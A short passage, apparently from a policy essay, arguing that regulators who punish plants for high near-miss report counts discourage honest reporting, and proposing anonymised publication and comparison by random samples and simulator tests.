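Near-miss records will also make careful companies appear to have more problems. A plant that encourages staff to report every bad recommendation might record 500 in a year, while a plant where staff fear blame might record five. If regulators punish the first plant for its high total, it will soon report fewer. Regulators could instead publish near misses without company names and compare plants by the random samples and simulator tests, which depend less on what staff choose to report.
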